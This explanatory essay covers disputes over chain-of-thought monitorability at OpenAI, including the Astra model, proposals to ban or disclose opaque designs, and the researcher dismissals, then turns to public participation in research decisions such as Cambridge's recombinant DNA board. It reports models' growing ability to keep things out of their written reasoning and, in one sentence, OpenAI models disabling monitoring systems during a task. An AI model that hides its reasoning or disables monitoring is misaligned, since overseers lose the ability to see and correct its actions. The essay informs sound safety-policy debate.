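In July 2025, about forty researchers raised this concern with the whole industry in a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They included people from Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute and five companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Meta. Korbak and Mikita Balesni led the work before either joined OpenAI, and the other authors included Jasmine Wang and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the researchers asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, report the results in system cards, and weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or release a model.

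Bowen Baker, a lead author at OpenAI, warned at the time that monitorability might be "extremely fragile" and named new model designs among the threats, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sound alarm*. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum advised companies to prefer designs that need a written chain of thought, "all else equal". This advice is weak protection because a company adopts a looped design when it is cheaper or better, and in that case the "all else equal" condition isn't met.

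By the summer, some employees of AI companies were discussing efforts to build models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid this change. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an internal OpenAI channel with about two dozen members, including Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, asking companies to agree not to pursue designs that prevent people from seeing a model's written reasoning. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

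At this stage, employees with the relevant expertise were questioning a research direction early and taking their objection to people who could act on it, much as a defender of industry research would hope. But only a small group knew there was a decision to make.

### The report on Astra

The Information, a technology news site, broke the story on 1 September and discussed it the next day in its programme *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026). It reported that OpenAI's Astra model used recurrent depth and that the technique had caused concern inside the company. A person with knowledge of Astra's development told the site that less of the model's thinking would be visible as a result, though The Information added that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself.

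Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines" in the industry. Pachocki replied within hours that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That puts Astra much closer to the 180-step model in the example above than to the 2,080-step one. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the news "very bad if true" and now called the clarification great news.

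Several critics had worried less about Astra than about the precedent it could set. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to help set an industry standard. Safety tests of Astra could not resolve that objection, because it concerns what the research could lead to.

OpenAI acknowledged in Astra's system card that monitorability had fallen. In one test of how well a model can follow instructions about what it writes in its reasoning, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time with chains of thought around 1,000 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A low score is safer because a model with that kind of control might be able to keep things out of its reasoning. Korbak, who was still at OpenAI, said the monitors the company actually uses read both reasoning and actions,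 and still worked reliably. The UK AI Security Institute did not have time to finish testing Astra's monitorability on longer tasks.

OpenAI attributes the fall to greater intelligence rather than the new design. Its chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay of 6 September, that the company's ability to rely on reading models' reasoning was "progressively diminishing". He said this was partly because models were getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and could do more without writing anything. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from the same month, doubts that this is the full explanation, because the fall was larger than earlier trends suggested and nobody seems to have predicted it. Outsiders can't tell whether the design contributed without comparing versions of the model with and without the looping, which only OpenAI could build.

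If the design caused much of the fall, companies could largely reverse it by giving up the design. If ordinary progress caused it, every company will face the same problem even with standard models, and a promise to avoid opaque designs would only slow the decline. OpenAI says in the system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned. It doesn't specify the limit, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a later model had crossed it.

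### Forbidding a design or requiring a result

People who agree that readable reasoning is valuable still disagree about what companies should promise. The exchange *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* sets out two options. The first is a rule about results, under which companies would use a model internally only if testers who tried hard to bring out its abilities could not get it to carry out serious sabotage without a monitor catching it. A company could adopt any design, provided its monitoring could still catch such sabotage.

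The reply favours a rule about designs, for two reasons:

1. A test of results comes after the company has trained the model. By then people have put months of work into it and want to use it, so they will argue over whether the test was fair. Retraining the model with another design would be extremely expensive, and a company would probably settle for a partial fix.
2. Tests cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that testers already know to look for. People reading a chain of thought can notice things they weren't looking for.

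The first proposal's author answered that clear evidence against a design makes it easier to get the design withdrawn. The other side doubted that the evidence would arrive in time. Suppose an opaque design lets each generation of a model do 20% more unwritten reasoning than the last. After one generation, testers could dismiss the difference as noise. After four, the amount would have slightly more than doubled, and the company would have built four generations of products on the design. This is a small-scale example of the Collingridge dilemma, and it favours deciding early. But a rule about designs needs a definition that researchers can't easily get round, and it might prohibit something that turns out to be harmless.

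Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (10 September 2026) would only require companies to disclose how much unwritten reasoning their designs allow, not to give up any design. The suggested measure is opaque serial depth, roughly the longest chain of steps a model can take before it has to write something readable. Researchers at Google DeepMind defined the measure, and Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* specifies how to calculate it. The reports would cover every general-purpose internal model, including research prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. Companies would also publish their policy on trading monitorability for performance.

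One proposal, made in a footnote, is that companies should reveal how much they are investing in such designs, for example the rough fraction of research computing and the number of researchers. This goes further than most disclosure proposals. It would tell outsiders about a research direction before it produced a model, which is close to what they would need to object in time.

### The dismissals

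Within weeks of the report on Astra, OpenAI began investigating the leak. Security staff called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with an outside safety researcher. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

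On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies. They asked the company to keep its promise on outside auditors, preserve monitorability and protect open discussion between its safety researchers and others. OpenAI said it agreed with all three requests and denied that it had dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

| Matter | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account | What the public doesn't know |
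|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | The stated reasons were pretexts for punishing safety advocacy or work with outsiders | What information was involved, and who received it |
| The leak about Astra | Investigators suspected them of passing on design secrets | All three deny sharing confidential information; Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters | Who spoke to The Information |
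| Signal | The company hadn't approved it, but its use wasn't the only reason | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | What the vanished messages contained |
| Contact with outside evaluators | The misconduct went beyond this | Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation; Balesni had permission to talk to Greenblatt | How far those permissions went |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself wasn't a problem | OpenAI gave this as the reason; she had asked for the access to be removed, opened one email by mistake and reported it | What else, if anything, OpenAI held against her |

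Several facts support the researchers. Korbak and Balesni say that nobody gave them specifics, and all three say they received no written explanation. OpenAI said publicly that it keeps employment matters private (The Indian Express, 2026), but privacy is no reason to withhold the details from the employees themselves. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to him with its concerns. The three had also sometimes defended OpenAI. After the report on Astra, Korbak wrote that the day a frontier company trained an unmonitorable model would be one of the darkest of the AI era, but that "this day is not today".

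Other facts support OpenAI's account, or are at least consistent with it. A company that finds a leak about its model designs has good reason to investigate people who were in contact with outsiders. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR the mishandling went beyond work with an evaluator. Employers often avoid putting the reasons for a dismissal in writing because a former employee could use them in court. Other OpenAI staff publicly criticised Astra's monitorability without any reported punishment. Both accounts could also be partly true, if the three broke a rule that managers would have overlooked in less troublesome colleagues.

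OpenAI has faced this kind of dispute before. In April 2024, it dismissed Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. OpenAI did at least tell him which document it was, so the public could form some view of whether dismissal was a fair punishment.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more cautious. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he is an interested party, but one would expect such fear when people lose their jobs and nobody explains which conduct was forbidden. In their letter, quoted by Financial Express, the three said that employees were increasingly unsure what they were allowed to do with outside experts. They asked OpenAI to write the rules down, which would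 do the company little harm even if every allegation against them is true.

### Why outsiders can't settle it

An outsider would need to know what designs the companies are working on to judge whether the researchers were right about opaque designs. That information is secret, and OpenAI was investigating a leak of it. An unnamed person who has dealt with the companies told Reuters that the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies consider crucial intellectual property, according to The Indian Express.

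Anthropic's agreement with METR has the same gap. The Wall Street Journal's account supports the stricter reading of its terms, in which Anthropic tells employees to share information with METR but excludes certain categories, including "model architectures", because of the high risk of leaks. METR can therefore investigate a great deal at Anthropic, but perhaps not whether the company is moving towards models whose reasoning cannot be read. It could still test how well monitors catch misbehaviour in the models Anthropic has already built, but those tests would not show what the next model will be like.

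Outsiders have had to rely on asking companies whether they use architectures whose reasoning cannot be read. *Total research transparency would be nice* reports that in an earlier assessment, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all said they did not. A friend of the post's author compared this to auditing a building's security without blueprints by asking whether anyone knows of doors that might be unlocked.

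Redwood thinks evaluators could verify a company's figure for opaque depth without seeing the design, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false figures to the evaluators. This is a clever way around the secrecy problem, but it only works if employees feel safe talking to outsiders. The dismissals made that less likely, and OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo requires Apollo to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches Apollo unprompted.

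European officials are in a better position. The EU's Code of Practice requires a company's report on each model to include a high-level description of the model's architecture and five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office could therefore ask OpenAI directly about recurrent depth, but the company would already have decided whether to use it by the time the report arrived.

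### What whistleblower law protects

Employees know about a research direction long before any of these outsiders, so the law on what they may reveal matters a great deal. Most American employees work "at will", which means an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. The law generally doesn't protect an employee for disagreeing with the chief scientist about model design. Whistleblower laws create exceptions, and the table compares the three most relevant to AI companies.

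| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US Senate bill from 2025 | EU Whistleblower Directive, as it applies to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breaches of federal law, security vulnerabilities, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of the AI Act |
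| Who may hear it | The attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power over the employee or the problem | Federal officials, Congress or people in the company | The company, the authorities and, under certain conditions, the public |
| Does it cover disagreement over research alone? | No | No | No |

SB 53 also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The law's protection is fairly strong where it applies. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

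Balesni's case shows how narrow the protection is. He took his proposal to a board member and an executive, and the act probably protects reports to people in those roles. But he would have to show that he had reasonable cause to believe he was revealing a specific and substantial danger. A worry that one design might lead to worse designs at other companies in two years is probably too general. His conversations with Greenblatt would fall outside the act whatever he said, because its list of recipients doesn't include outside safety researchers, METR or journalists.

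The European directive is less strict about speaking publicly, which it allows if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. But choosing a looped design doesn't violate the AI Act, and a researcher in San Francisco would probably struggle to rely on European employment protections.

Employees noticed this gap in 2024, soon after the public learned that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from criticising the company. Kokotajlo had refused to sign his, though he believed it would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. That June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that concerned them weren't yet regulated.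 They asked companies to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.

Legislators could adopt the last part of that request by adding approved evaluators to the list of people who may receive a protected report. Protecting employees who simply disagree with a project would be harder. A law that let employees reveal any secret project they thought unwise would make it impossible for companies to keep secrets, and an employee with a grudge or a job offer from a rival could use it too. A more practical law would list certain changes that employees may always report to an official or an approved evaluator, such as a design that substantially increases unwritten reasoning. Employees would then not have to prove that the change was dangerous or illegal, and the company's design would not become public.

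### No agreement between companies

Nearly everyone in this dispute says they want the industry to act together. OpenAI's statement on the dismissals said that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment". Pachocki has called for companies' voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. But by early December, no agreement between companies to avoid opaque designs, or even to disclose them, had become public.

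Competition law may be part of the reason AI companies hesitate to jointly give up models whose reasoning cannot be read. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled by promising not to do so. AI companies that jointly gave up a cheaper design would have a much better motive, but customers would still pay more, and the companies' lawyers might not want to test in court whether the motive justified the agreement. Separate commitments in similar words would reduce the legal risk, and a government rule would largely remove it. A simpler reason to hesitate is that a company would lose money if it kept the promise and a rival didn't.

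The case for a rule has moved from message boards to legal journals and magazines. In *Suspicious Minds*, published in Lawfare on 18 November 2026, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that companies shouldn't make their models more capable in ways that make them harder for people to scrutinise. Their concern grew more pressing that autumn when, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its models had disabled monitoring systems during a task.

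The White House Accord is the closest thing to a common commitment. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed on 3 December to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways. A company could meet that standard by monitoring only its models' actions, and the published milestones don't require it to keep the models' reasoning readable.

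## Public participation in decisions about research

The dispute over unreadable reasoning was almost entirely among experts and employees. Lay people had a much larger part in an earlier dispute. In 1976 and 1977, a board of nine residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, judged whether Harvard and MIT could safely do experiments that alarmed some Harvard biologists.

### The Cambridge review board

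Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. They usually grow it in bacteria, and in the 1970s some biologists feared that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that paid for much of this research, graded laboratories by how well they contained such organisms, from P1 (the least strict) to P4. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), it announced a public meeting about the building work in a local newspaper's classified section, without mentioning recombinant DNA, and few people came. In June a Boston weekly put the story on its cover, and the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, called hearings.

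After the second hearing, the city council voted 5 to 4 to halt P3 and P4 experiments for three months, according to *Current Opinion*, an article published at the time in the campaigning magazine Science for the People. Scheffler writes that the halt covered all recombinant DNA work. *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the dispute, says the halt lasted six months, perhaps because the council extended it.

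James Sullivan, Cambridge's city manager, chose the board's members and explained his choices in a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976). He had rejected a mixture of supporters and opponents because he thought each side would try to win over the neutral members. He had also rejected a panel of scientists because scientists disagreed about the hazards and most already had a settled view. The members he chose included a nurse, an infectious-disease doctor, a structural engineer, a hospital secretary, a businessman who had been mayor, and the city's health commissioner as chair. The board wasn't entirely neutral, because it also included Sheldon Krimsky, an academic whom Scheffler describes as aligned with Science for the People.

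The board could hire consultants and ask the universities for laboratory plans and reports from their safety committees. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours. It found unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. On 7 February 1977 the council voted 9–0 to enact almost all of the board's recommendations. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported the next day that the vote had ensured that the research would survive in the city.

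The NIH's rules came with its grants. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made them binding on everyone in the city, whoever paid for the work, and added several requirements:

- Institutions had to train their staff, test altered organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to detect whether the organisms survived in workers' bodies.
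- Each institution's safety committee had to include a member of the community with no ties to the institution.
- A new city committee reviewed every proposal and inspected laboratories.
- Nobody could do experiments that needed stricter containment than P3 with specially weakened host organisms.
- Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratory.

The fine was small, but the city could stop research by closing a laboratory, and the ban applied before anyone had done the forbidden experiments. The board had great power over the safety of the research but no say in whether it was worth doing, because the city had asked only about public health. It didn't consider whether scientists should alter genes at all, and called the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering "beyond the scope of our charge".

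Cambridge's law slowed some scientists down. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city prohibited work that the NIH allowed, and Harvard biologists had to borrow space elsewhere until their laboratory was ready. When the biotechnology company Biogen was choosing a site in 1980, an investor warned it about the city's committee. Biogen came anyway, partly to be near Harvard and MIT, and partly because Cambridge had already settled its rules while neighbouring towns had not. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, had given up on a site in one of those towns, Somerville, after 200 residents turned out to discuss its plans.

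By 1979 the committee had too few members left to enforce the city's rules, and a 1978 ordinance had unintentionally repealed them. The city council revived the residents' board in 1980 to study commercial manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). The council passed a new law in 1981, after the board had negotiated with Biogen. Biogen avoided a full yearly public review of its permit by accepting annual inspections.

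By 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had rules of this kind, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology research in the world. Scheffler argues that stable local rules helped the industry grow. The universities probably did more to attract it, but the history is good evidence that letting residents judge research needn't drive it away.

### Local law, professional agreement and public money

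Scientists had already tried to set their own limits. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to agree on safeguards. They mainly discussed how the research should proceed rather than whether it should. Their agreement had no legal force, but sixteen months later it became the basis for NIH rules that scientists had to follow if they wanted grants.

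In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread among mammals. The pause affected 21 projects, ten of which the NIH later exempted. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a system for reviewing such proposals before funding them. Officials had also asked privately funded researchers to pause, but could not make them. That gap was still open in May 2025, when President Trump ordered a strategy for governing risky virus research done without federal money.

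| | Cambridge | Asilomar | Virus research pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Elected councillors, advised by residents | Mostly biologists | Federal officials |
| What gave it force | City law | Professional agreement, then conditions on grants | Control of public funding |
| Did it bind private research? | Yes | No | No |
| Nearest equivalent for private AI research | State laws; permits for data centres | Joint commitments by researchers or companies | Conditions on government contracts |

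Frontier AI companies pay for most of their own research, so a pause in federal grants would hardly affect them. The government could attach conditions to its contracts instead, but these are small compared with the companies' other business. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, a tiny fraction of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend on computing.

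Public funders can let people influence the research they fund. Venkatasubramanian, Gebru and colleagues (2024), in *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society CCC Workshop Report*, describe a meeting of 53 people, about half computing scholars and half advocates for, or members of, communities that AI systems affect. The report recommends that funders consult such communities when writing calls for proposals and choosing reviewers. This would give people a say before anyone picked a project, but only over work that depends on grants. Participants also worried about how much industry and government set the research agenda.

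AI researchers held their own Asilomar meeting in 2017 and agreed on 23 principles, one of which is that AI systems designed to improve themselves must be subject to strict safety and control measures. No funder made the principles a condition of funding, and researchers who want to follow them still work for companies that can reassign or dismiss them.

Of the three, only local law applied to private research, but Cambridge's version would be hard to copy for AI. The city acted to protect its residents' health, and Massachusetts' highest court later confirmed, in a case about toxic chemicals, that towns could impose stricter rules than the federal government. An escaped bacterium would have threatened the neighbours first, but an AI model can do harm far from the town where it was trained. A town could refuse a data centre because of its noise or water use, but the company could build in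 another town and train the same model there. California, New York and Illinois can regulate more widely than a town, though none of their new AI laws prohibits a line of research.

### What AI companies have asked the public

OpenAI made its first large attempt at public participation in May 2023, when it offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratically deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Nearly a thousand teams applied. One winner had samples of Americans discuss how a chatbot should handle medical advice, vaccine information and wars, then drafted policies from their answers. At least about three-quarters of participants supported each policy. OpenAI had said from the start that the results wouldn't bind it, at least for the time being. Its main practical response was to set up a team to collect public views on how its models behave.

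Anthropic's experiment that year, Collective Constitutional AI, went as far as training a model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, a list of principles for a chatbot. Participants voted on statements and could add their own. The researchers kept statements that different groups of voters supported and dropped those that divided people, such as one putting the common good ahead of individual rights. The resulting constitution overlapped by roughly half with Anthropic's own and put more weight on objectivity and accessibility.

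The researchers trained one small model on each constitution. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social categories. Anthropic sold neither model. In 2024 it added one of the public's principles, on respect for disabled people, to the constitution for Claude 3, so the thousand participants had a small effect on a commercial product.

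In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of a study in which more than 1,000 people around the world ranked possible answers to difficult requests and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their preferences with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Most agreed with it. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some passages, put off other changes, and rejected a few, including one that would have let models produce political content tailored to particular groups. OpenAI listed these decisions publicly, so readers could at least see where it had overruled the participants.

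The most recent public consultation began on 14 September 2026, when Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* and invited anyone to comment for six weeks. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide the company's models from 2027. Microsoft had worked on it for five or six months and consulted experts before publishing it. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reports that the open questions included whether AI should respect a user's boundaries and how it should treat someone in a sensitive state. Microsoft had already taken firm positions on other questions, such as whether its AI is conscious (Microsoft says it is not) and whether models might deserve rights. Readers will be able to judge the effect of the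 public's comments by comparing the final code with the draft.

One of the draft's rules touches on research choices. As Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise it, models must never hide their reasoning from human auditors. The rule as they describe it governs what a model does and leaves the choice of design to Microsoft. Someone worried about designs like the one in OpenAI's Astra could have asked Microsoft to extend the rule by promising not to build models that reason extensively in a form people can't read.

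Microsoft had chosen its main research goal ten months earlier. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Axios that the company was starting its own effort towards superintelligence and that he would lead the team (*Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025). In a post the same day, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) called "what kind of AI does the world really want?" probably the most important question of our time. Microsoft had already decided to start when the post appeared, so a public answer against superintelligence would have come too late to affect that decision.

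All four exercises dealt with how a model should behave once the company had decided to build it, and none let the public decide what a company researches. In *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, Frazier (2026) argues that such efforts fall short even on behaviour, because a few employees still choose the values in private and no outsider enforces them. He also asks what gives any public process the right to bind a private company. Cambridge could point to its elected council's duty to protect health, but a panel that a company recruits has no such authority unless the company agrees to be bound.

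Companies have a reasonable case for starting with behaviour. Ordinary users know whether they want a chatbot to be blunt or gentle, and a company can test their preferences without revealing its plans. But the company could still ask about goals in general terms. A question such as "Should we try to automate AI research within two years?" would reveal nothing that OpenAI hadn't already announced.

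### Polls and the superintelligence statement

Pollsters have asked more basic questions than the companies have. The table summarizes three American polls, one by the Pew Research Center, one by Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project (a think tank), and one for the Future of Life Institute.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 5,410 adults, August 2024 | Are you more concerned that the government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | Too far 21%; not far enough 58% |
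| Gallup | 3,128 adults, April–May 2025 | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or have AI develop as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules? | Keep the rules 80%; develop quickly 9% |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, September–October 2025 | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | Not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never, 64%; support for fast development with little regulation 5% |

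Gallup's poll is the best evidence about pace because its question included a downside. But 79% of Gallup's respondents also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people evidently want both caution and a US lead, and respondents didn't have to choose between them. All three polls predate the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, so opinion may have changed. None included people in other countries whom the research could affect.

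The third poll's 64% combines people who would wait for proof of safety with people who answered "never". The first group might accept the imaginary Larkfield's project to replace its human researchers once the evaluators had approved it, but the second group would not. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so it had an interest in a large combined figure.

In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement made public support a separate condition, unlike the employees' *Pacing the Frontier* letter of the following summer, which was about speed. Without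 public support, the ban would stay in place even if scientists unanimously declared superintelligence safe.

The statement is not binding, and it doesn't specify how to measure buy-in. A poll, a referendum and a vote in Congress could all give different results, and a majority in one country might approve a system that most of the world opposed. Its two conditions also depend on each other, since many people would presumably change their minds if scientists reached a consensus. The public would need to hear the scientists' case before giving a considered answer, and an ordinary poll doesn't allow for that.

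### Whether lay panels can do the job

The oldest complaint about lay judgement is that people don't know enough, and the same worry led Kitcher to reject simple majority rule over science. A citizens' assembly tries to solve this problem by giving ordinary people time to learn about an issue, question experts and discuss it before they vote. The Cambridge board is good evidence against the complaint. The Harvard Crimson asked George Wald and Matthew Meselson, biologists on opposite sides of the dispute, about the board's work, and both were impressed. Wald, who opposed the research, said the board had done well in "educating itself" and had "exercised sober judgement", even though it had just decided against him.

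Lay panels have handled trade-offs in AI sensibly. In 2019 British researchers asked two juries of 18 people whether AI systems should explain their decisions, even if this made the systems less accurate. The jurors generally preferred accuracy for medical diagnosis and explanations for recruitment and criminal justice. That distinction is defensible, and a single survey question about whether AI should be "explainable" would have missed it. But jurors depend on what the organisers show them, so a company that picked the witnesses could strongly influence the verdict.

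Making a panel representative is harder. Sullivan picked the Cambridge board himself, and nine people are too few to reflect a city. If one resident in ten holds a certain view, a random panel of nine has a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of including nobody who holds it. For a panel of 100, the chance is about 1 in 38,000. Random invitations don't fully solve the problem, because most people decline. Britain's climate assembly invited 30,000 households in 2019, and fewer than 2,000 people volunteered. The organisers therefore chose members to match the population in age, education and other characteristics, including how worried they were about climate change.

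Ireland offers a rare chance to check whether a citizens' assembly reflects public opinion. In 2017, 64% of the assembly's voting members supported allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. A year later, 66% of voters in a referendum voted to remove the constitutional ban. The questions weren't identical and one case proves little, but the assembly's views were close to the public's.

Delay is a stronger objection when companies release models every few weeks. Cambridge took seven months to get from its moratorium to its law, and a developer releasing a model every 35 days would release six in that time. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found in 2020 that full citizens' assemblies took nearly a year on average, and smaller citizens' juries about five weeks. A panel would be a poor way to approve each release, but research goals last much longer. Altman announced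 OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher about 29 months before the date he set for it, which would be enough time for even a slow assembly if it began early.

A slow panel can also lead to deaths by delaying useful medical research, and it gives rivals elsewhere time to get ahead. If Science for the People's account is right, the Cambridge council limited the first risk by stopping only some experiments while the board met. An AI company could do the same by continuing most of its work while a panel considered one project.

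Companies may also use consultation mainly for publicity. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues describe a workshop where participants complained about token community representatives. Governments have disappointed citizens too. In 2019 President Macron of France promised to pass on a citizens' climate convention's proposals "without filter". He rejected some and his government weakened others, and the convention's 150 members later rated the government's handling of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average. The OECD's figures are more encouraging. Among 55 processes with data, public authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in about three-quarters of cases. But the OECD had counted nearly 300 processes in total, and authorities may be more willing to report successes.

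Public attention can fade even where participation has legal force. When Biogen applied to expand in Cambridge in 1982, no resident came to the hearings to object. By then the city needed jobs and taxes. Vellucci privately told the head of the Genetics Institute that he wanted the company in Cambridge, but that at the hearing, "I'm going to roast you." Such a hearing may look rigorous even though the main questioner has already made up his mind.

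A company could answer the charge that public participation is just publicity by letting an independent body write the question and choose the witnesses, and by promising beforehand to respond to each recommendation with reasons. OpenAI came close to the second of these in 2025, when it published which changes it had accepted and which it had refused. No frontier developer is known to have let an independent panel ask whether one of its research projects should go ahead.
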